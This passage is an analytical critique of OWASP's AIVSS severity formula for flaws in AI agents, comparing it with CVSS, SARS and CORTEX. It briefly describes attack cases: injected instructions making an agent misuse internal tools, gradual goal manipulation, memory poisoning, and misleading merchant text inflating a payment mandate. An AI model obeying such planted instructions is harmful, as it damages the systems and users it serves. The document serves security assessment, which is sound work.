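In the tool-misuse example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that anyone on the internet can reach. The agent has access to a company's internal code-generation tools and uses them to infect internal systems. OWASP rates all six kinds of harm High, which gives a CVSS score of 9.4.

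| Step | Goal manipulation | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 1 |
| Self-modification | 1 | 0.5 |
| Factor sum | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Gap (10 − CVSS) | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Uplift | 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52 |
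| CVSS + uplift | 7.08 | 9.92 |
| After the mitigation factor of 1.00 and rounding | 7.1 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |

The agent in the tool-misuse example has the higher factor sum, but its uplift is only about a tenth as large because its CVSS score is already close to the maximum of 10. The uplift therefore can't be used to measure how dangerous an agent's capabilities are.

The goal-manipulation score is only just High, and it depends on generous scores for some factors. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because the attacker's conditioning changes its goal. But under OWASP's definitions, an agent that can change only its instructions gets 0.5, and 1 is for an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or can write and run code. With 0.5 for self-modification, the sum falls to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP also gives the assistant 1 for language, which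 is meant for agents that use tools based on ordinary language, even though it counts no tools in this case. If both factors were 0.5, the score would be 6.3.

The CVSS scores are also questionable. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active in both vectors. In CVSS this metric concerns people other than the attacker, but OWASP's reason for goal manipulation is that the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant. If other users receive the wrong results only when they ask the assistant something, Passive would fit and the CVSS score would stay Low. If the assistant works without being asked, None would fit, the CVSS score would be 6.3 and the AIVSS score would be 8.6, an uplift of 2.3 instead of 5.0.

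The tool-misuse attack seems to involve only the attacker. Setting its User Interaction to None gives a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, which leaves no room for uplift.

### How the formula behaves

With a factor sum of 8 and the default threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS, so one CVSS point changes the result by only 0.224. The table shows the effect on one flaw from each CVSS band.

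| CVSS score | No mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Low) | 8.0 (High) | 6.6 (Medium) | 5.3 (Medium) |
| 4.0 (Medium) | 8.7 (High) | 7.2 (High) | 5.8 (Medium) |
| 7.0 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.7 (High) | 6.2 (Medium) |
| 9.0 (Critical) | 9.8 (Critical) | 8.1 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |

Without mitigation, every flaw in such an agent is rated at least High, and every flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more is rated Critical. This makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS already places many flaws near the top of its scale, and AIVSS would place even more there.

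When a flaw has a low CVSS score, the factors can affect the result more than the CVSS score does. In the goal-manipulation example, changing one factor by half a point moves the result by 0.38, while changing the CVSS score by a whole point moves it by 0.37. Deciding whether the agent's logs are "partial" can therefore change the result as much as a detailed assessment of how much data an attacker could steal. With a CVSS score of 9.4, changing a factor by half a point moves the result by only 0.03.

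Flaws in the same agent keep their CVSS order if the assessor gives them the same factors, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, but the order of flaws in different agents can change. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 0 stays at 7.0, so the flaw in the assistant that gives inaccurate results ranks above it. OWASP intends this reordering and tells companies to prioritize fixes by AIVSS score rather than CVSS score.

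The threat multiplier adds at most 0.3 points to the score when attackers start using an exploit that has already been demonstrated. In the goal-manipulation example, it adds about 0.15. The first demonstration of an exploit adds 2.4 points in that example, enough to raise a flaw from Medium to High.

The formula also gives odd results for CVSS scores near zero. With a factor sum of 8, a CVSS score of 0 would produce an AIVSS score of 7.8, so an assessor who applied the formula to a harmless finding would rate it High.

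OWASP comes close to this problem in its advice on large uplifts. When the uplift is much bigger than the CVSS score, it recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, and warns that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". Lowering the CVSS score hardly changes the AIVSS score in these cases, but a patch that works does reduce the actual risk, because attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. The advice makes more sense for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

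### What mitigation does to the "floor"

Mitigation can bring an AIVSS score below the flaw's CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a "baseline risk floor" to which the uplift adds. The CVSS score is a floor before mitigation, because the uplift can't be negative, but the mitigation factor multiplies both the CVSS score and the uplift. In the tool-misuse example, strong mitigation gives 9.92 × 0.67 = 6.6, which is 2.8 points below the CVSS score of 9.4 and moves the flaw from Critical to Medium.

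It is reasonable to lower the score of a well-protected system, as CVSS does through its Environmental metrics. However, AIVSS's formula also discounts the technical flaw, even though OWASP justifies the limit of 0.67 by the risk that remains from the agent's own behaviour. Applying the multiplier only to the uplift would have preserved the floor.

The mitigation factor also caps the result. Since CVSS plus uplift can't exceed 10, no flaw with partial mitigation can score above 8.3, and none with strong mitigation can score above 6.7. If a company successfully claims strong mitigation for an agent, none of that agent's flaws can be rated High or Critical. Flaws with low CVSS scores benefit much less. Strong mitigation lowers the goal-manipulation example to 4.7, which is still more than twice its CVSS score.

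Some protections could count twice. Suppose the invoice agent, with its factor sum of 5.5, has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.6. The company then requires a manager to approve every payment.

- If the assessor only lowers autonomy from 1 to 0, the score falls to 8.3.
- If the assessor also counts the approval as partial mitigation, it falls to 6.9.
- If the assessor counts it as strong mitigation, it falls to 5.6.

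The same control can change the score by anywhere from 0.3 to 3.0 points. OWASP's definitions allow all three readings, since the first factor covers human approval and the mitigation factor covers any effective protection. Guardrails pose the same problem, because strict ones already lower the non-determinism score.

An agent's tools can raise the AIVSS score twice. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate harm to subsequent systems in CVSS. Assessors then score the breadth of those tools as a separate factor.

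### Three versions of the formula

The first form of AIVSS was a weighted sum of conventional and AI-specific metrics. Precize lists nine AI-specific metrics, including model robustness, data sensitivity and ethical implications, along with a multiplier for more complex models. These metrics probably come from the first form. Precize attributes them to version 0.5, but OWASP's contents list for that version has ten "amplification" factors and none of these metrics.

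A weighted sum adds each part independently, so an AI-specific property adds the same number of points to a trivial flaw as to a critical one, and a very severe flaw can't get a very high score unless the other parts are high too. Metrics such as ethical implications also meant that the score partly rated the AI system in general, whereas CVSS rates a single flaw.

Version 0.5 followed on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). It gave the CVSS score and the agent's score equal weight by averaging them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used this version with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no reduction for mitigation:

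AIVSS = (CVSS + agent score) ÷ 2 × 0.97

Here the agent had its own score out of 10, not an uplift. Averaging keeps the result between 0 and 10, but a harmless agent can then lower a serious flaw's score. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 would get 4.6 in an agent with a score of 0. That contradicts OWASP's idea that an agent's capabilities amplify a flaw, because having few capabilities shouldn't make the flaw less severe than it would be in ordinary software.

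The additive formula in version 0.8 fixed this. The next table shows the scores from both formulas for OWASP's two examples and for a case in *Beyond the Mandate* where a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3. This implies an agent score of about 4. All figures use a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Case | CVSS | Agent score or factor sum | Version 0.5 formula | Version 0.8 formula |
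|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) |
| Case in *Beyond the Mandate* | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |

The change raised all three scores by at least one point and moved each flaw up one or two bands. The payment flaw went from Medium to Critical, though neither the flaw nor the agent had changed. An AIVSS score reported without its version is therefore hard to interpret, especially since *Beyond the Mandate* still used version 0.5 five months after version 0.8 came out.

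Version 0.5, which used averaging, sometimes understated severe flaws, but the additive formula in version 0.8 makes it harder to tell severe flaws from mild ones in a capable agent. With averaging, one CVSS point changed the result by 0.485, whatever the agent's score. With the additive formula and a factor sum of 8, one point changes the result by less than half as much.

### Limits that OWASP states

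OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells assessors never to average scores across findings, which means a company can't use the average score of an agent's flaws as the agent's security rating.

OWASP's warning to people who use the scores also applies to the formula that produces them, though OWASP doesn't acknowledge this. Taking 65% of the gap between 2.1 and 10 makes sense only if equal distances on the CVSS scale represent equal differences in severity, and CVSS scores are themselves a ranking by expert opinion. Adding the ten factors also assumes that each half point represents the same increase in severity.

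Small score differences within a severity band mean little. OWASP says to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High. This rule is workable for setting deadlines, but it makes small judgements near a boundary very important. In the goal-manipulation example, half a point on one factor decides the band.

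AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, which makes it easy to treat the two scores as interchangeable, but OWASP cautions that they aren't directly comparable. A company that sorted both by number in one list would tend to rank flaws in its agents above equally severe flaws in its other software.

The AIVSS formula requires a CVSS score from version 4.0. Version 3.1 can give the same flaw a different score, as it did for Kiro Web. Both of EchoLeak's published CVSS scores are for version 3.1, so someone would have to write a version 4.0 vector before calculating its AIVSS score.

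OWASP calls the mitigation limit of 0.67 a "provisional anchor". The framework's designers agreed on the number rather than deriving it from measurements of how well protections work. OWASP plans to adjust it once organisations report such data, and invites comments. This number alone keeps every strongly protected flaw at or below 6.7, so a modest change could have large effects. At 0.75, the tool-misuse example would score 7.4 and be High again.

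Assessors must report the final score, but OWASP makes it optional to record the CVSS score, factor sum, multipliers and uplift. Without those values, a reader can't tell whether a score of 7.1 comes from a serious flaw in a simple agent or a minor flaw in a powerful one. The two need different repairs, and OWASP advises choosing a repair based on which factors contribute most to the uplift.

### The planned SSVC companion

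OWASP is also working with partners on a version of SSVC for agents, which would recommend an action instead of calculating a number. It intends companies to use this version together with AIVSS. An early draft is public in CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, but its introduction is still a placeholder.

The draft takes three inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much power the agent has, and how much harm a compromise could do to the organisation or the public. Each input has three levels, and each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four actions, called Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle and Immediate.

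CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* explains how to rate an agent's power. An assessor considers how freely the agent can act, how much it adapts to its surroundings, and how predictable and traceable it is. The answers determine whether the agent is rated a "copilot", "specialist" or "prime mover". Sixteen of the 27 possible sets of answers lead to "specialist", so most agents may end up in the middle level. An agent with little power to act can still be a "prime mover" if it adapts constantly and nobody can trace its behaviour, which doesn't fit CERT/CC's definition of that level as "broad autonomy".

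CERT/CC wants organisations to rate the agent as a whole, and to repeat the rating periodically or after significant changes, rather than rate it for every flaw. This avoids the ambiguity in AIVSS about whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. But because the draft rates the whole agent and doesn't use a CVSS score, two flaws in the same agent will usually get the same action unless attackers have got further in exploiting one of them or one could do much wider damage.

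If the invoice agent is a "specialist" and a compromise would disrupt a major business function, a flaw with no known exploit gets Scheduled. A public exploit raises that to Out-of-Cycle, and active attacks raise it to Immediate.

The draft and the AIVSS formula give different weight to evidence of attacks. In CERT/CC's table, moving from a public exploit to active attacks makes the action more urgent in eight of nine cases, while moving from no known exploit to a public one does so in only three. In the AIVSS formula, active attacks hardly change the score once an exploit is public, but moving from no known exploit to a public one nearly doubles the uplift. OWASP intends companies to use both, so when criminals begin exploiting a flaw, a company could see the score rise by only 0.1 while the recommended action changes to an immediate fix.

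A separate tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, avoids arithmetic on ordinal scores. Users mark each AIVSS risk factor as present in an agent, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated, and link the agent's known vulnerabilities to the factors they affect. The tool discards absent factors and sorts the rest by status, then by CVSS severity. It accepts CVSS 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0, so it could handle EchoLeak. But because it sorts by status first, a Medium vulnerability linked to a factor marked present ranks above a Critical one linked to a factor not yet evaluated.

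## Whether agents need a score of their own

The case for AIVSS, or for any separate severity score for agents, depends on three claims:

1. CVSS rates a flaw without regard to where an organisation deploys the software.
2. An agent's capabilities change how much harm the same flaw can do.
3. Assessors can rate those capabilities consistently and combine them with a CVSS score into one number.

A security team could agree that agents are dangerous and still have no use for a separate score for them. If CVSS can already account for deployment, the team could use more of its existing metrics instead. A separate score would also mostly add noise if assessors can't agree about an agent's capabilities.

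### What CVSS can already record

CVSS Base scores leave out the deployment, but customers can adjust them with the Environmental metrics. Those metrics and the ones for harm to subsequent systems cover much of what makes an agent different from other software.

| Property of the agent or the attack | Where CVSS 4.0 can record it |
|---|---|
| A person has to approve the harmful action | User Interaction |
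| The agent can damage other systems through its tools | Impact on subsequent systems |
| The damage could seriously injure people | The Safety value for subsequent systems |
| The agent keeps no usable logs | Integrity impact |
| The attack works only some of the time | Attack Requirements, which has only two values |
| Planted text stays in the agent's memory for months | Recovery, which doesn't change the score |
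| The agent can rewrite its own instructions | No metric |

The last two rows are real gaps in CVSS. An attack that corrupts an agent's memory for months can get the same score as one whose effects end with the session.

OWASP's own example is less convincing. In it, an SQL injection flaw is worse in an agent that can email the data out than in a passive reporting tool. If an attacker can already read the whole database through the reporting tool, CVSS counts a high loss of confidentiality in both cases. The agent only gives the attacker another way to get the same data out. The flaw is worse if the agent can also alter other systems, but CVSS has metrics for that.

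Another OWASP example shows how much the CVSS score depends on how the assessor fills in those metrics. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent at a water-treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water and starts an automated decontamination. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of only 6.9 (Medium) because it rates the harm to subsequent systems as None. Yet when OWASP scores the agent's capabilities, it describes the plant's physical infrastructure as "downstream" systems. If the assessor rates the impact on the integrity and availability of those systems as High, the CVSS score becomes 8.3. If the plant's operator also judges that the attack could predictably cause serious injuries and uses the Safety value, the score becomes 9.2, the same as OWASP's AIVSS score for the example.

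Customers have to work out these adjustments themselves, but they would have to do similar work with AIVSS. The maker of an agent framework can't know whether a customer's agent acts without approval or what it remembers, so the customer has to rate those factors.

### Counting the same capability twice

An agent's capabilities almost certainly affect the harm a vulnerability can cause, but the CVSS score may already reflect some of them, as it may with the agent's tools.

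In the tool-misuse example, the agent's access to the company's development systems raises the score in four places. OWASP rates the harm to subsequent systems as High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. It then gives the agent a full point for tools because the agent can use those internal tools, another for identity because the agent can enter internal systems as a developer, and a third for multi-agent interaction because the agent works with other agents in the development pipeline.

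The effect is small in this case. At OWASP's default settings, a full point on any factor adds 0.097 × (10 − CVSS) to the score, which is only 0.06 when the CVSS score is 9.4. The effect is larger for less severe flaws, reaching almost 0.5 when the CVSS score is 5.0. OWASP's example of cascading failures has a CVSS score of 7.1, which already includes serious harm to downstream agents. Removing the full point for multi-agent interaction would lower its AIVSS score from 9.4 to 9.1, which is still Critical.

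The water-treatment example avoids this double counting only because OWASP left the harm to other systems out of the CVSS score. Including that harm would give a CVSS score of 8.3 and, with the same capabilities, an AIVSS score of 9.5.

Some examples also count the flaw twice, once as the flaw itself and once as a capability that makes it worse. In the untraceability example, the flaw is that the agents' logs are missing or wrong. OWASP also gives a full point for opacity because of this, which raises the AIVSS score from 7.8 to 8.3. In the access-control example, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. OWASP calls this "the core vulnerability" and also gives it a full point for persistence.

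In OWASP's impersonation example, the agent belongs to the attacker, who uses it with a deepfake to extort a chief executive. OWASP gives full points for autonomy and tools because the deepfake agent works alone and can generate voices and video. The uplift of 1.9 therefore measures the attacker's agent. OWASP wants companies to respond to a large uplift by restricting their own agents, but doing so couldn't lower this score.

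### Whether assessors agree

The main published evidence on agreement between raters comes from *Beyond the Mandate*, the August 2026 analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol. One rater first scored 48 threats to the protocol with version 0.5 of AIVSS. Eight other raters from universities and industry then independently scored 25 of those threats. Each scored the same five threats plus one of two batches of ten, for 120 ratings in all.

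The participants filled in the 11 CVSS Base metrics and the ten agent factors. The researchers used these to calculate each score, which determined the severity band. The band matched the original rater's in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%). Two participants who rated the same threat got the same band about 92% of the time.

Strong agreement is easier to reach if most threats belong in one band, and only eight of the 48 threats had reached High in the original scoring. The researchers therefore also calculated two statistics that correct for chance and give partial credit for near misses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to uneven bands, was 0.984. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, with a 95% interval from 0.520 to 0.978. The low end of that interval is below 0.61, the researchers' benchmark for good agreement, although they had set it for AC2.

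This is encouraging for AIVSS, but the participants had more help than OWASP's document gives. They practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire specified which system design to assume. The researchers also tightened the definitions. For example, an attack could get points for non-determinism only if a language model's decision helped it succeed. By that rule, OWASP's supply-chain example, in which a tampered library runs an attacker's code at startup, should get 0 for non-determinism instead of 1.

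The researchers reported agreement on bands but not on the ten individual factors. Medium covers scores from 4.0 to 6.9, and a half-point change in one factor changes a version 0.5 score by 0.24, so two people could disagree about several factors and still give scores in the same band. In version 0.8, the same change has a larger effect than in version 0.5 on flaws that CVSS rates below 5.0, and a smaller effect on those rated above 5.0. Agreement could therefore be better or worse under the current formula, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of it.

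Agreement also doesn't make a score accurate, because eight people can apply a formula in the same way even if it ranks flaws badly. To check the ranking, someone would have to compare AIVSS scores with the harm that attacks caused.

### Ten examples and two ways to read them

The table lists OWASP's ten scored examples for version 0.8, in order of CVSS score. All ten use the default threat multiplier and include no reduction for protections.

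| Core risk | What happens in the example | Factor sum | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | An attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.5 | 9.4 (Critical) | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | Typed instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.0 | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | A tampered library takes over the host computer | 6.5 | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) |
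| Access control | An agent uses an administrator's leftover credentials | 8.0 | 8.7 (High) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Impersonation | A deepfake helps an attacker extort a chief executive | 7.5 | 7.4 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | A message to one agent causes errors in others | 8.0 | 7.1 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Critical systems | False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 7.5 | 6.9 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |
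| Memory manipulation | An insider corrupts an agent's database, and it leaks company data | 7.5 | 5.8 (Medium) | 8.9 (High) |
| Untraceability | Logs are missing or wrong across several agents | 6.5 | 5.3 (Medium) | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | An assistant gradually starts giving inaccurate results | 6.5 | 2.1 (Low) | 7.1 (High) |

CVSS rates three of the examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High.

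According to OWASP, AIVSS reveals danger that CVSS misses. A team that strictly followed these CVSS scores would see a label suggesting little urgency on the problem affecting a city's water supply and would address six others first. It might never get to the assistant with the shifting goal.

The opposite reading is that AIVSS makes it harder to set priorities. The AIVSS scores span only 2.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the CVSS scores. AIVSS hardly changes the order of the findings here, although OWASP says it can reshuffle them significantly. Only impersonation and cascading failures change places, and their AIVSS scores differ by 0.1. The water supply is still seventh. Because OWASP tells assessors to ignore differences within a band, the team now has seven equally urgent problems instead of the three it had under CVSS.

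The second reading fits the table better, but the table is a poor test of AIVSS. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so a real list of findings would probably contain more minor ones. Every agent in the table is also powerful, with a factor sum of at least 6.5. AIVSS should be most useful to a company that finds the same flaw in agents of very different power, but none of the ten examples covers that case. For instance, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 gets an AIVSS score of 6.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 2, and 8.9 in one with a factor sum of 8.

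OWASP wants a committee to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release. This classification determines how much testing and human oversight the agent needs. The committee could also use the ten factor ratings for this, without adding them to any CVSS score.

### Other ways to combine an agent's capabilities with CVSS

Researchers outside OWASP have tried averaging the two kinds of score, reporting them separately, and building a new score that doesn't start from CVSS.

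The payments study averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, as version 0.5 of AIVSS does. Payments under the protocol need signed authorisations called mandates. In one of the study's demonstrations, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. Misleading terms and a quote from the merchant lead the agent to prepare a mandate for up to $80, and the user approves it, so no signature is forged. *Beyond the Mandate* gives a CVSS score of 8.3 to the central threat in this attack, which is that outside material misleads the agent before anything is signed. With a factor sum of 6.5, AIVSS lowers the score to 7.2, so a score designed for agents rates this attack on an agent as less severe than CVSS alone does.

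The averaging also affected which attacks the researchers demonstrated, because they built demonstrations only for the eight threats that AIVSS rated High. This excluded the flaw that lets an attacker reuse an old mandate, whose score averaging had lowered from 8.9 to 6.3.

AIVSS did make one useful distinction, between a shopper with one agent and a shopper with several. CVSS gave the reuse attack the same score in both cases, while the AIVSS score rose to 6.7 when several agents could reuse the same mandate at once. Both scores are Medium, though, so the difference wouldn't change a decision based on severity bands.

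Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, report CVSS and an agent score side by side. They rate "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent new abilities. A language model reads each skill and gives it 0 to 3 on five properties: how easily someone's text can redirect it, how sensitive its data is, how irreversible its actions are, how far harm could spread, and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills. The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) is a weighted sum on a scale from 0 to 10:

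SARS = (2 × redirection + 1.5 × data + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × spread + 2 × combination) ÷ 2.7

Data and irreversibility get lower weights because they overlap with harms that CVSS already measures. The lower weights are a sensible response to double counting, but they have little effect. In Hossain and colleagues' own check, skills that corrupt an agent's memory score 6.65 with these weights and 6.59 with equal ones.

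They keep the two scores separate because a combined number would hide informative disagreements between them. Their main example is skills that expose data or bring in unsafe outside software, which they say score low under CVSS and high under SARS. The table gives average CVSS scores for malicious skills and the SARS scores calculated from the average ratings.

| Type of malicious skill | CVSS | SARS |
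|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 4.2 (Medium) | 6.3 (Medium) |
| Memory poisoning | 4.5 (Medium) | 6.6 (Medium) |
| Privilege abuse | 4.1 (Medium) | 6.2 (Medium) |
| Prompt injection | 3.6 (Low) | 5.7 (Medium) |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.6 (Low) | 5.2 (Medium) |
| Supply chain | 2.3 (Low) | 5.1 (Medium) |
| Data exposure | 1.8 (Low) | 5.1 (Medium) |

SARS is higher in every row, but no average reaches the SARS High band. On Hossain and colleagues' public leaderboard, 164 of 1,299 evaluations got a High or Critical CVSS score, while only 48 got a High or Critical SARS score. Their case study, a skill that controls a Windows desktop, scores 10.0 on CVSS and 8.0 on SARS. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that CVSS underrates agents.

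SARS also doesn't measure how severe a flaw is. Hossain and colleagues score a hypothetical skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes messages at the user's request. It gets a 7.2, or High, though it does only what its description says. That score could help someone decide whether to install the skill, but it doesn't identify anything to repair.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in general from 0 to 1. It sorts failures from more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups, including prompt injection, discrimination and deepfakes. Likelihood and impact make up 35% of the score. The rest comes from ratings of the system's social context, the rules that govern it, its technical exposure, its deployment and the risk left after controls. CORTEX covers harms that CVSS does not, such as a biased hiring decision, but none of its ratings is specific to an agent's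 autonomy or tools.

Its treatment of governance is odd because passing an outside audit could make a system look riskier. A company whose AI management has passed such an audit gets a higher governance rating than one whose processes are only documented, and a higher rating raises the risk score.

### What the rival scores' tests measured

Hossain and colleagues tested their method on 78 skills known to be malicious and 22 harmless ones. They report that the language model flagged every malicious skill and none of the harmless ones, but their results table gives a precision of 0.96, which can't be right if there were no false alarms. The test measured the model's verdict (benign, suspicious or malicious), which is separate from SARS. Skills with no identified problem scored much lower on SARS, at about 1.7, but the same model made both judgements from the same prompt. CVSS also separated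 those skills from the malicious ones, giving them an average of 0.

The results depend heavily on which model makes the judgements. Across four models, the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, and the average SARS score from 1.7 to 5.6. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend combining several models' judgements. People given clear definitions may agree more closely, as the participants in the payments study did, but SARS has no equivalent test with human raters.

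Muhammad and colleagues tested CORTEX by simulation. For ten kinds of failure in a general-purpose assistant, they varied the inputs slightly at random 1,000 times and recalculated the scores. Prompt injection originally scored 0.756, and its median score in the simulation was 0.755. Small changes to the inputs therefore make small changes to the score, as one would expect of a weighted sum, but the simulation doesn't test whether the inputs were right.

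CORTEX's arithmetic also limits how much the failures' scores can differ. All ten have the same ratings for context, governance, exposure, deployment and remaining risk, which contribute 0.4375 to every score. The two lowest-scoring failures got 0.438, so likelihood and impact seem to have added nothing. Even the most likely and harmful failure in this assistant could not score above 0.79, and a Critical rating starts at 0.85.

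Neither group compared its scores with losses from real attacks. In the payments study, the researchers showed that all eight High threats were possible, but on a system they had built themselves because no complete public one existed. They didn't demonstrate a matching set of lower-rated threats, so their results can't show that AIVSS ranked the threats correctly.

### Harmful outputs that aren't security flaws

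Severity scores also determine payments in bug bounty programmes, where a company pays outsiders who report flaws, usually more for a Critical flaw than a High one. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues that basing payments on these scores works for security flaws in AI systems but not for harmful outputs. If a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's order, CVSS can score the loss of confidential data. But a model that writes hateful text on request may not have leaked or altered any data or gone offline, so CVSS may have nothing to score.

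Barlow doesn't think the Environmental metrics solve this, because they still adjust the severity of a technical flaw. The harm from hateful text depends on who sees it, and would be much worse in the marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow therefore wants each company to agree on its own severity table, based on the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the worst case for that company. Intigriti, the bug bounty company Barlow writes for, uses CVSS for security flaws and tables of this kind for harmful outputs. It sells that service, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

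Some AI companies already separate the two. Microsoft used ordinary CVSS for EchoLeak, as Amazon did for Kiro Web, while OpenAI generally assigns no CVE number to a jailbreak. But some findings are hard to classify. The hidden text in a candidate's CV changes only a score, but CVSS can count that as a loss of integrity. It may be better to separate findings by whether an attacker got around someone else's security policy, whatever form the result takes.

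Tables designed for one company also make severities harder to compare, because two companies could rate the same output differently and both be right about their own losses. Such tables suit a bounty programme, which only has to decide what a report is worth to the company paying for it, but they would be less useful in a public database.

Barlow's distinction shows a problem with OWASP's goal-manipulation example. AIVSS raises the score because of the assistant's memory, opacity and other properties, but none of the ten factors covers what people use its inaccurate answers for. An assistant that gives the wrong opening hours and one that gives the wrong drug dose could get the same AIVSS score. If the CVSS score of 2.1 is too low for the second assistant, it is because the score leaves out information about the patient.

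### Advisories, adoption and autonomy

If autonomy makes flaws more dangerous, there may be signs of it in public security records. OWASP released its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the report lists CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports instead of the plausible threats in the previous year's edition.

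OWASP examined 53 open agent projects on GitHub, 28 of them coding agents. Help Net Security gives these counts of published security advisories:

| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |

The workflow automation platform n8n has more advisories than the next three projects combined. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, OWASP found that the number of advisories appears to depend on how widely people use a project and how active its community is, not only on its autonomy.

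Advisory counts are an unreliable measure of how dangerous an agent is. A popular project attracts more people who look for flaws, and a well-run one publishes what they find. A highly autonomous agent with few users might have no advisories because nobody has examined it.

However, the finding doesn't refute the idea behind AIVSS. OWASP claims that autonomy increases the harm from each flaw, and a count of flaws doesn't measure harm. A better test would compare the losses from similar flaws in agents with different degrees of autonomy but similar numbers of users.

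A company that uses a frequently updated project could need a new AIVSS assessment before it has finished the last one. OWASP wants companies to repeat the assessment whenever a material change adds an agent, tool, model or memory store, and it expects developers, security staff, compliance officers and business owners to contribute. Seven of the 53 projects release new versions daily or faster, according to VPN Central.
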